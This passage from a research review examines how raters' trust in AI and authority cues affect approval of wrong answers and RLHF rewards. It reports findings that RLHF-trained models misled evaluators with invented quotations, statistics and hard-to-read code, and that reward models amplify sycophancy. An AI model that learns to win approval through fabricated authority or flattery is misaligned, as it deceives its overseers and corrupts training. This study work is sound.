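These results suggest that α is positive and β is close to zero. But with about 50 people per source, the first experiment was likely to detect a difference between AI and human sources only if it was about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. The labels also described accuracy explicitly, which gave participants a sensible reason to adjust their trust. By contrast, a rater who sees "NASA astronomers agree" has to judge whether the source is reporting NASA's view correctly, and may well judge an AI differently from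 a person.

### A neutral manner

An answer can also sound authoritative because it is impersonal. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a risk budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants first read a recommendation from a group of experts, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts' estimates were exaggerated. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. With some participants in each group, it also explained things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

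The neutral assistant that made no reference to the participant's background was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and so did tailoring alone. If these reductions were additive, the two together would have reduced the effect by about 14 points, but the actual reduction was 3.6 points and not statistically significant.

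Sundar's theory can explain why warmth made the assistant less persuasive, since he expected human traits to weaken the presumption that a machine is objective. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, but neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed how competent participants thought it was. Warmth and tailoring also changed the length and readability of the answers, and their separate effects were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for these. No participants talked to a human adviser, so a neutral manner might be just as persuasive in a person.

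The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The experts had no chance to reply and the question had no correct answer, so these decisions don't count as false approvals.

### Source, cue and correctness in one experiment

No published study appears to vary all three relevant factors: whether people think an AI or a person wrote an answer, whether its text contains an authority cue, and whether it is correct. Allan and colleagues varied the source and used both right and wrong suggestions, but their authority cue was a label outside the text.

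*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study. In its fourth experiment, 263 people answered questions about physics, logic and other subjects, then discussed five of them with either GPT-5 or another participant. After each discussion, they could revise their answer and then learned which answer was correct. The adviser was right on either two or all of the first four questions. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. The table shows how often participants then adopted the adviser's answer.

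| Adviser | Right about two of the first four | Right about all four |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 90% |

A perfect record added 35 points for GPT-5 and 6 for a person, an interaction of 29 points. The interaction is also significant in log-odds (p = 0.002). If a good record works like other reasons to trust a source, this is evidence that such reasons can have a much larger effect when they favour an AI than when they favour a person.

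There are several reasons not to read the table as an estimate of β. People observe a track record, and nothing in the wording of the answers conveyed it. Participants read only that they were talking to "an advisor". Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% recognized it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought their adviser was an AI. The people who made this mistake changed their answers about as often as those who knew their adviser was human. GPT-5's messages were also roughly four times as long as the human advisers' messages. The interaction could therefore come from the text, since a good track record may mainly help an adviser who can also give a fluent explanation.

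When advisers were wrong, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of participants and human advisers persuaded 33%. When they were right, the rates were 78% and 65%. GPT-5's advantage was larger for false claims (30 points) than for true ones (13 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. These rates average across good and mixed track records. An earlier experiment in the same series, with GPT-4.5 as the only adviser, compared track records for false claims. GPT-4.5 persuaded 96% of participants after a perfect record and 71% after a mixed one, but these groups had only 24 and 21 participants, who had been very unsure of their initial answers.

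The third experiment gives some idea of how much the AI's text contributes when people know the source. Participants were, on average, 95% confident in a correct answer. Some then saw only the message "The LLM Assistant says", followed by the wrong answer, while others discussed the question with the assistant. The bare message changed 17% of answers and the conversation changed 42%. The additional 25 points come from what the assistant wrote, which included explanations, flattery and replies to objections as well as any authority cues. Jones and colleagues had told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

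Feedback also mattered. When participants in the third experiment did not learn the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 38%, a difference that was not significant. Raters often work without an answer key, so a good record may do little to make an AI more persuasive in ordinary rating work, and the 29-point interaction may not appear there.

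An experiment on authority cues could reuse much of this design. It would show short answers with fixed wording, half of them wrong, under a human or an AI label, and add a named expert, a citation or an expression of certainty, one at a time. If one version combined the cues, as in "NASA astronomers agree that no planet has more", the researcher could not tell which cue caused an effect. For citations, the researcher could also randomize whether the links are real, as in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), where some participants received accurate references and others invented or broken ones. Testing one cue with 500 judgments of wrong answers in each of the four cells (human or AI label, with or without the cue) would take about 2,000 such judgments, plus as many of correct answers.

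## Counting how often raters approve wrong answers

An experiment on how often raters approve wrong answers also needs to include right answers, because a rater who approves more wrong answers may be approving more answers of both kinds. To check for this, a researcher has to compare each verdict with an answer key and count four outcomes: right answers approved, right answers rejected, wrong answers approved, and wrong answers rejected.

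### The four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose raters judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers from a model, then another 100 of each after the developer trains the model further. The counts in the table are hypothetical.

| | Approved before | Rejected before | Approved after | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 20 | 88 | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 65 | 35 |

The false approval rate rises from 40% to 65%, and approval of right answers rises from 80% to 88%. Rejected right answers also matter, because a rater who distrusts AI might reject every answer about the moons, including the right one, "Saturn", and still seem excellent in a study that looked only at wrong answers.

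The overall approval rate rises from 60% (120 of 200) to 76.5% (153 of 200), although the model's share of right answers stays at 50%. The raters have become worse, with errors in 38.5% of their verdicts instead of 30%. A developer who sees only the approval rate may conclude that the model has improved. If the raters had gone on approving 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the model would have had to raise its share of right answers to about 91% to get the same approval rate.

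The false approval rate also differs from the share of approved answers that are wrong. In the example, this share rises from 33% (40 of 120) to 42% (65 of 153). If the model were right 90% of the time, only 5% of the same raters' approvals would be wrong before and 8% after. Unlike the false approval rate, which describes how raters handle a certain kind of text, this share describes the resulting data and depends heavily on how often the model is right.

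*Machine Bullshit* (2025) shows that high ratings can be misleading. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top score of 5, considerably more than before. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a benchmark called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. These results don't provide a false approval rate, because a response can use misleading language without giving a wrong answer.

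### Leniency and the ability to tell right from wrong

Raters may approve a wrong answer because they are lenient or because they can't tell that it is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how correct it is, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for right answers and another, with a lower average, for wrong answers. The rater approves an answer if the impression exceeds a threshold.

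The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). It is zero if the rater can't tell right from wrong. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative criterion means that the rater is lenient. If H is the approval rate for right answers and F is the false approval rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

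The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.842 | 1.175 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | 0.385 |
| d′ | 1.095 | 0.790 |
| Criterion | −0.29 | −0.78 |

The raters have become more lenient, and d′ has fallen from about 1.10 to 0.79. If only their leniency had changed, they would have approved 91% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones. If only d′ had changed, they would have approved 75% and 46%. Greater leniency therefore accounts for about 19 of the 25 points by which approval of wrong answers rose.

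Default trust should mainly make raters more lenient. In the two-by-two test's formula, it adds the same amount to the perceived quality of right and wrong answers, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. An authority cue that appears in every answer would do the same. But a cue would reduce d′ if it discouraged raters from checking or appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The human label on news comments in the study by Nahar and colleagues also seems to have reduced d′.

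The criterion describes raters' verdicts but can't show why they changed. Raters who relax their standards produce the same approvals as raters who keep their standards but read answers that all look a little more convincing. A researcher can tell these two causes apart only by keeping the text the same and changing something else, such as the source label.

Leniency, like trust that a rater gives equally to both answers, has no effect on a pairwise comparison. Under the same assumptions, a rater who compares a right answer with a wrong one picks the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. In the example, this probability falls from 78% to 71%, entirely because d′ is lower. A company that switches to pairwise comparisons would therefore avoid the effect of leniency, but not the errors that raters make because they can't tell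 right answers from wrong ones.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the criterion, a study would need about 70 independent judgments of right answers and 70 of wrong ones in each condition. To have the same chance of detecting the change in d′, it would need about 670 of each. These figures assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Pooling the verdicts of strict and lenient raters makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical rater, so it is better to estimate each rater's threshold separately where there are enough judgments.

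### Agreeing with an expert system's mistakes

Researchers studied people's approval of wrong machine advice well before language models. In Dijkstra (1999), *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, 71 people received incorrect advice from an expert system. Of these, 36 agreed with it every time and 35 disagreed at least once. If everyone judged the same number of cases, the false approval rate would be at least 51%, even if the other 35 never agreed.

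The people who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less of the material and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system. He based this on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion similar to the heuristic-systematic model.

This is plausible, but participants' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in. Some may have put in less effort because they found the cases easy, whatever they thought of computers, and might have accepted a person's bad advice just as readily. Agreement with incorrect advice alone also can't show whether they were lenient or unable to see the mistakes. The low recall scores suggest they hadn't looked closely enough to see them.

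### False approvals before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues produced the best-known count of how often raters approve language models' wrong answers. They used models with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

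Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only 75% and 100% counted as approval. An unsure evaluator who chose 50% therefore counted as rejecting the answer, but an unsure rater with no "I don't know" option may well approve it.

The table shows the results before and after RLHF. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two models, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of answers in this task and the other with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

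| Task and source of reward | False approval rate | Evaluators' error rate | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from this task | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Because the models' accuracy hardly changed, the last two columns also show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong answers. Approvals include both right and wrong answers, while errors are approved wrong answers plus rejected right ones. Subtracting the change in errors from the change in approvals therefore cancels the approved wrong answers and leaves twice the change in approved right answers. In the first row, that change is (6.0 − 15.6)/2, or about −5, so for every 100 answers, right or wrong, evaluators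 approved about 5 fewer right answers and 11 more wrong ones. In the second row they approved about 1 more right answer and 8 more wrong ones, and in the third about the same number of right answers and 14 more wrong ones.

If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have approved more right answers too. They didn't, so they must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first row, their error rate after RLHF was higher than chance.

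The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't affect the result. There are only about 100 such questions in each row, which leaves considerable uncertainty. If each answer counts as one independent judgment, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point increase in the first row runs from about 11 to 38 points. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators in the first row, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators did not try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

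Evaluators judged a model's answers from before and after its training without knowing which version had written them. Any credit they gave an answer for coming from an AI should therefore have been the same in both cases, so the rise in false approvals comes from differences in the answers' text.

Some of the text's persuasiveness came from authority cues. The model trained with RLHF supported a wrong answer about a passage on open-access publishing with invented quotations and figures on the economic benefits. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. But the model also argued more consistently, and its reasoning mistakes were harder to spot. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote, so the 18-point increase in programming probably has little to do with cited experts or a confident tone.

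The results don't measure default trust. It may account for some of the 41.0% before training, but there was no comparison group of evaluators who thought that a person had written the answers. Wen and colleagues had also dismissed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for the reading task because of low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. Dismissing them was sensible when hiring evaluators, but it probably removed the people with the most default trust.

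### Problems with the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in how these models were trained. The training code cut each passage in the reading task to fewer than 500 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn a higher reward only by sounding convincing.

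The first author of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was deliberately given limited information, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

They then retrained a model for the reading task with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They used the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both models, and had the model being trained reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

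The evaluators' verdicts still show how people judged those particular texts, but these findings make it doubtful that ordinary RLHF produces such texts. The evidence is weaker for the other two rows of the table, because Chandna and colleagues did not retrain those models. However, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to follow.

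Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation either, so the false approval rate for their retrained model is unknown. It could have risen even though the model became more accurate. Suppose it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Out of 100 answers, raters would have approved about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones after it. They would have approved slightly fewer wrong answers despite becoming much worse at catching them.

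### Advisers that are always wrong

Wen and colleagues' evaluators never learned whether their verdicts were right. Four experiments by Jones and colleagues, published in November 2026, show how much such feedback can matter. In each, participants discussed five questions with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer, correct or not.

The third experiment compared conversations with one-line messages. It also varied whether the AI got all or none of the first four questions right, and whether the 420 students were told the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students then switched from a correct, confident answer to the AI's wrong one on the last question.

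| | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students relied on the AI's record when they received feedback, but the record made no significant difference when they didn't. The first two experiments showed the same pattern for questions participants were unsure about. With feedback, the AI persuaded 95% of people if it had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

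Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it rather than gain it. This fits the first two experiments, but in the third, students who had seen the AI proved right followed it much more often than students who got no feedback. Trust may have more room to grow when people are confident in their own answer.

Students without feedback could partly tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.93). Surprisingly, rejecting some of its wrong answers did not make them trust the AI less later. Raters without an answer key might likewise reject several of a model's answers and still approve its next mistake as readily as before.

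The one-line messages gave students nothing to evaluate. On the same four questions, without feedback, students adopted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A conversation therefore raised acceptance of right answers by 56 percentage points and of wrong answers by 16, compared with a bare answer. The text helped students tell right from wrong but also made mistakes more persuasive. This analysis was exploratory, and whether an answer was right depended on which AI a student had, but trust did not differ later, which suggests that the choice of AI had little influence.

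People may also follow an adviser they know is poor. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although it had persuaded 61% of them on the last question. People who enjoyed thinking hard about problems resisted the AI slightly better than others did, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not.

Appeals to authority seem to have contributed little. Advisers made them in 6% of conversations across all four experiments. When the AI and the participant disagreed, these appeals were associated with less persuasion, but the association disappeared after controlling for other strategies. Flattery was associated with more persuasion. These correlations don't establish causation, because the AI chose its strategy partly in response to what people wrote and appealed to authority more when people disagreed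 with it.

### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five questions, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. When the participant and adviser disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had any track record, the rates were 83% and 50%.

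The last question gives a cleaner comparison, because the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Participants adopted GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. These rates give a d′ of 0.44 and a criterion of −0.55 for GPT-5, and 0.83 and 0.03 for human advisers. The lower criterion shows that participants were clearly more lenient towards the AI. They may also have been worse at telling when it was wrong, but with 263 people the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

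This leniency looks like default trust, but GPT-5's longer and more fluent messages could equally explain it. What participants were told about the adviser doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the first two experiments, they read that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. The third experiment described the one-line message as a hint from an experimental AI assistant, but seems to have kept the neutral description for conversations. The 25-point advantage of conversations over one-line messages may therefore reflect the different descriptions as well as the different text.

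The most relevant evidence on default trust comes from the fourth experiment, where some people mistook a human adviser for an AI while responding to the same kind of text as those who didn't. They adopted the adviser's answer 51% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. But with 123 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 18 points either way, so a substantial effect can't be ruled out. The people who mistook a human for an AI may also have had unusually fluent advisers.

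### Isolating the machine's own authority

To isolate the effect of an AI's authority, a researcher needs to show raters the same answers, half of them wrong, with randomly assigned AI and human labels. Conversations don't work for this because their text varies by participant. Dijkstra and colleagues used the same arguments under both labels in 1998, but they reported beliefs about the adviser and the problem rather than approvals of right and wrong answers.

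The simplest version would add one group to the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, showing its members the same one-line message but attributing it to another participant instead of an AI. If 17% of people follow the AI's wrong answer and 12% follow the person's, default trust adds 5 percentage points. The original experiment showed one-line messages to 217 people. If the new group also had 217 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 11 points or more. A proper test would therefore need more people or more questions per person.

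With both right and wrong answers, the researcher can estimate the effects on leniency and discrimination in one model:

z(approval rate) = b₀ + b₁·right + b₂·AI + b₃·right·AI

Here "right" is ½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one, and "AI" is 1 under the AI label and 0 under the human label. Under the human label, d′ is b₁. b₂ measures how much more lenient raters are when they think an AI wrote the answer, and b₃ measures how much the AI label changes d′. If default trust only makes raters a little more lenient toward every answer, b₂ will be positive and b₃ will be zero. A negative b₃ would mean that raters check an AI's answers less carefully or less well.

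The researcher should not reveal the correct answers during the experiment. Feedback would teach raters how reliable each source was, and the label's effect would soon depend on which questions were selected. People with nothing at stake may go along with any adviser, so raters also need an incentive to be accurate, which Jones and colleagues did not provide.

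## Working out how much of the bias reaches the training reward

Default trust can make raters more lenient without changing what a model learns from them. Training favours answers that score higher than the model's other possible answers to the same question. If raters give every answer the same extra credit for coming from an AI, the differences between the scores stay the same.

### When default trust cancels out

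Developers commonly turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which Miroyan and colleagues also fitted to votes on search answers. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

Here u is perceived quality, q + s + αc + βsc, as in the two-by-two test. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 73%. If an AI wrote both answers, s appears in both terms and cancels:

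u_A − u_B = (q_A − q_B) + (α + βs)(c_A − c_B)

Default trust can then affect the choice only through βs, and only if one answer contains an authority cue that the other lacks.

Suppose A is "Jupiter. NASA astronomers agree that no planet has more" and B is a plain "Saturn." All parameter values here and below are illustrative. Let the quality gap be −1, the cue gap 1 and α = 0.6. If default trust doesn't change the cue's effect (βs = 0), the difference is −0.4 and raters choose the wrong answer 40% of the time. Without the appeal to NASA, they would choose it 27% of the time. If βs = 0.8, the difference is +0.4 and they choose it 60% of the time. They choose it more often than the right answer once βs exceeds 0.4.

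In the votes on search answers, the measured coefficient for a one-unit advantage in irrelevant citations was 0.27. If NASA's name had the same coefficient, the wrong answer would win 33% of the time. The comparison is loose because the unit is a normalized difference in the number of citations.

Default trust does not cancel out when the rater knows that a person wrote one of the answers. With s = 0.8, an AI's plain "Jupiter" would beat a person's plain "Saturn" 45% of the time instead of 27%.

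### Raters who check less

Trust may also change how carefully raters read. Suppose raters who trust the AI look up fewer facts, so the quality gap counts for half as much. For the same pair, the difference is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and raters prefer the wrong answer 52% of the time even though βs is zero.

It is uncertain whether default trust has this effect. In Dijkstra's study, people who always agreed with the expert system reported less mental effort, but in Nahar and colleagues' study of news comments, the fastest readers were those who thought a human was the main author.

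The table shows how reduced checking and a stronger cue would affect different kinds of pairs.

| Pair of AI answers | Full checking, βs = 0 | Full checking, βs = 0.8 | Half checking, βs = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with a cue against right without: wrong one wins | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| Equally good, only one has a cue: that one wins | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong against right, both or neither with a cue: wrong one wins | 27% | 27% | 38% |

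A developer with an answer key could use the last two rows to find out how trust affects raters' choices. If trusting raters choose the wrong answer more often than other raters even when both answers cite an authority, they are probably checking the answers less. If they differ from other raters only when one answer has a cue, the cue is probably more persuasive to them.

### Absolute ratings

In an absolute rating, the rater judges one answer alone, so s does not cancel. Suppose a rater approves an answer with probability σ(u − t), where t is the approval threshold. Suppose also that, without default trust, u is 0.5 above the threshold for the right answer and 0.5 below it for the wrong one. The rater then approves the right answer 62% of the time and the wrong one 38%. With s = 0.8, these rates rise to 79% and 57%. If the wrong answer also cites NASA, adding α = 0.6 and βs = 0.8 to its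 u, the rater approves it 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the right answer without a citation.

The effect on training depends on what the developer does with the verdicts. One simple method is to train the model to imitate only the approved answers. If half of the original answers are wrong and none contains a cue, default trust raises the share of wrong answers among the approved ones from 38% to 42%.

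If the developer instead trains a reward model to predict the log-odds of approval and uses its predictions as the reward, s adds 0.8 to the score of every answer. The differences in score between answers to the same question stay the same, so s cancels out.

### How a reward model generalizes the bias

A reward model that receives only the question and the answer can't separate α from βs. It learns a single value for the cue and applies it to questions no rater has seen.

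A reward model can spread the bias to questions on which raters showed none. Suppose that half of the questions are easy to check and half are hard. When two answers are equally good, raters prefer the one that mentions NASA 50% of the time on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, or 65% overall. A reward model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of question learns to add about 0.6 to the reward for the cue on all of them. A better reward model could learn separate values, so this is close to the worst case. But the value of a feature does vary by question in real votes. For longer answers, Miroyan and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.334 overall and 0.156 on factual lookups.

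Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue this about raters under stress. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, preferences depend on the rater's state, and the reward model fits the average over all the states in the data. Differences that cancel across raters act as noise, but a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging, even if raters work independently. The two researchers offer this as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it. The same arithmetic applies to default trust if most raters have it.

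Taking a majority vote among raters can make a shared bias worse. If each of three independent raters has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer, the majority prefers it about 65% of the time. If each rater's chance is 40%, voting reduces the error, and the majority prefers the wrong answer about 35% of the time.

A high reward for authoritative wording is not evidence that raters trusted the AI, because a reward model can also favour authority cues for unrelated reasons. If better answers tend to contain more citations, for example, the model may learn to reward citations instead of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several such features, which are correlated with one another and each carry some information about quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as evaluators and found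 that they preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time. Miscalibration rates exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, which can make an answer sound expert without making it more accurate.

### How optimization magnifies a small gap

During RLHF, developers usually reward high scores but penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, if one answer's reward exceeds another's by Δr, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(kΔr), where k measures how strongly the developer optimizes.

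Suppose a model answers the moons question with a plain "Saturn" 80% of the time and with "Jupiter" plus the appeal to NASA 20% of the time, and k = 5. With full checking and βs = 0, the wrong answer's reward is 0.4 lower than the right answer's, and its share falls to 3%. With half checking, its reward is 0.1 higher and its share rises to 29%. With full checking and βs = 0.8, its reward is 0.4 higher and its share rises to 65%. So training can turn a small majority preference among raters into a large change in behaviour.

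The result is different if the model can also give the right answer with the same cue. Suppose it starts with four equally likely answers: "Saturn" and "Jupiter", each with and without the appeal to NASA. With full checking, the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 0.7%, whether βs is 0 or 0.8. The model learns to say "Saturn" and to mention NASA almost every time. With half checking, about 8% of its answers remain wrong. In this example, a stronger cue mainly changes the style of the answers, while reduced checking also makes them less accurate. A stronger cue makes the model less accurate when it has no equally well-supported right answer, which is more likely on hard questions.

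Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the same mechanism for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with an exponential function of the reward among the original model's answers. This holds for any measurable feature, including wrong answers that cite an authority. They also show that a reward gap between agreement and correction can come only from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the original model almost always gives one kind of answer, training has little to amplify.

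Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, agreement received the higher average reward. They then had another model produce several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

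The test supports the account of optimization, but it used instructed responses and didn't vary authority cues. It also doesn't show why the reward models favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. This preference would matter most when the person asking the question also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena.

### What still depends on human judgment

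In 2026, developers use automatic checks and model graders as well as human ratings in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They rarely publish how much of each goes into a particular model, so outsiders can only say where each is suitable.

Automatic checks work when a program can decide whether an answer is right. A developer can run code against tests, compare a mathematical result with a known answer, or run a proof through a proof checker. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Raters' trust has no direct influence here, because citing an expert does not help a program pass its tests. But a faulty check can still reward wrong answers. For example, the German space agency's page ranks Saturn behind Jupiter, and an answer key based on that sentence would reward "Jupiter" every time.

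Human preferences are still important for questions no program can settle, such as whether an explanation is clear, advice is sensible or a summary of a historical dispute is fair. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe RLHF as still widely used, with paid annotators, often contractors, supplying the comparisons. Raters often find it hard to check the content when judging such questions, so cues can influence them more.

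Model graders, often called LLM judges, do much of the same work as human raters more cheaply. They compare or score answers, and developers use the results to evaluate models and as rewards. If a grader learned from human preferences, raters' trust in AI can affect its scores indirectly. An automatic check can grade a short factual answer, but a long answer to the same question may need a person or a model grader to judge its explanation.

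### When the rater is a model

The algebra is the same for a model grader. Any credit it gives to all AI answers equally cancels when it compares two of them, but the effect of authority cues on its scores does not.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had six models compare pairs of answers, then added a fake citation to one answer in each pair and had the models compare them again. The models kept their original verdicts in 66% to 87% of cases, compared with 86% to 93% when they rejudged unchanged pairs. The citation therefore made almost no difference to GPT-4-Turbo's consistency (85% with it, 86% without) but greatly reduced ChatGPT's (66% with it, 91% without). Fabricated quotations and book references influenced the models more than fabricated web addresses did.

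*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of absolute ratings, found that citations had little average effect. It tested seven models that graded answers from 1 to 10, and reported the effect of each cue in detail for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over nine sets of questions, a plausible academic citation raised that model's scores by 0.02 points, while the negative version of the authority cue lowered them by 0.79. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered scores by almost half a point, and a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer raised them by about 0.8.

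These results may be compatible, because an average near zero can hide increases on some answers and decreases on others, and even a small change can reverse a close comparison. The models also differ, and most in both studies are well behind the best current ones. The results suggest that a developer can't assume a model grader reacts to authority as people do. A claim of popular support seems to have made Llama-3.1-8B a stricter grader.

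Source labels can also influence a model's choice between two answers. In Nahar and colleagues' study, models rated flawed comments about the same under every label, but each model saw one label at a time. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave the two answers in each pair different labels. On everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Each test used only 100 pairs, so the size of this 18-point shift is uncertain. Across all the tests, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the labels in its reasons, so reading a grader's explanations would not have revealed the bias.

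A grader without an answer key may have to work out the answer itself, and an authority's endorsement can lead it to the wrong one. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 small and mid-sized models multiple-choice questions with a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". Wrong endorsements generally did more harm when the endorser ranked higher. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without an endorsement. A first-year medical student's wrong endorsement lowered this by 2 percentage points and a board-certified physician's by 36. The model also became more confident when the physician's endorsement misled it. The models were answering questions, not grading, but a grader that reads "NASA astronomers agree" could make the same mistake.

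Asking a model whether it trusts algorithms is a poor way to predict how it will use their output. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms on 27 tasks. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The models then saw ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and bet on one of the two. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half of the trials. The models nevertheless bet on the algorithm more often, up to 70% of the time for predicting students' performance.

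Those results come from mid-2024 models, and the pattern has since changed. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, average stated trust was close to neutral and favoured algorithms more often than before. The newer models were also much better at choosing the stronger predictor. Their bets still favoured algorithms, but the effect was small and statistically borderline. Developers should therefore remeasure a grader's bias when the grader changes.

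### Models that learn what their grader wants

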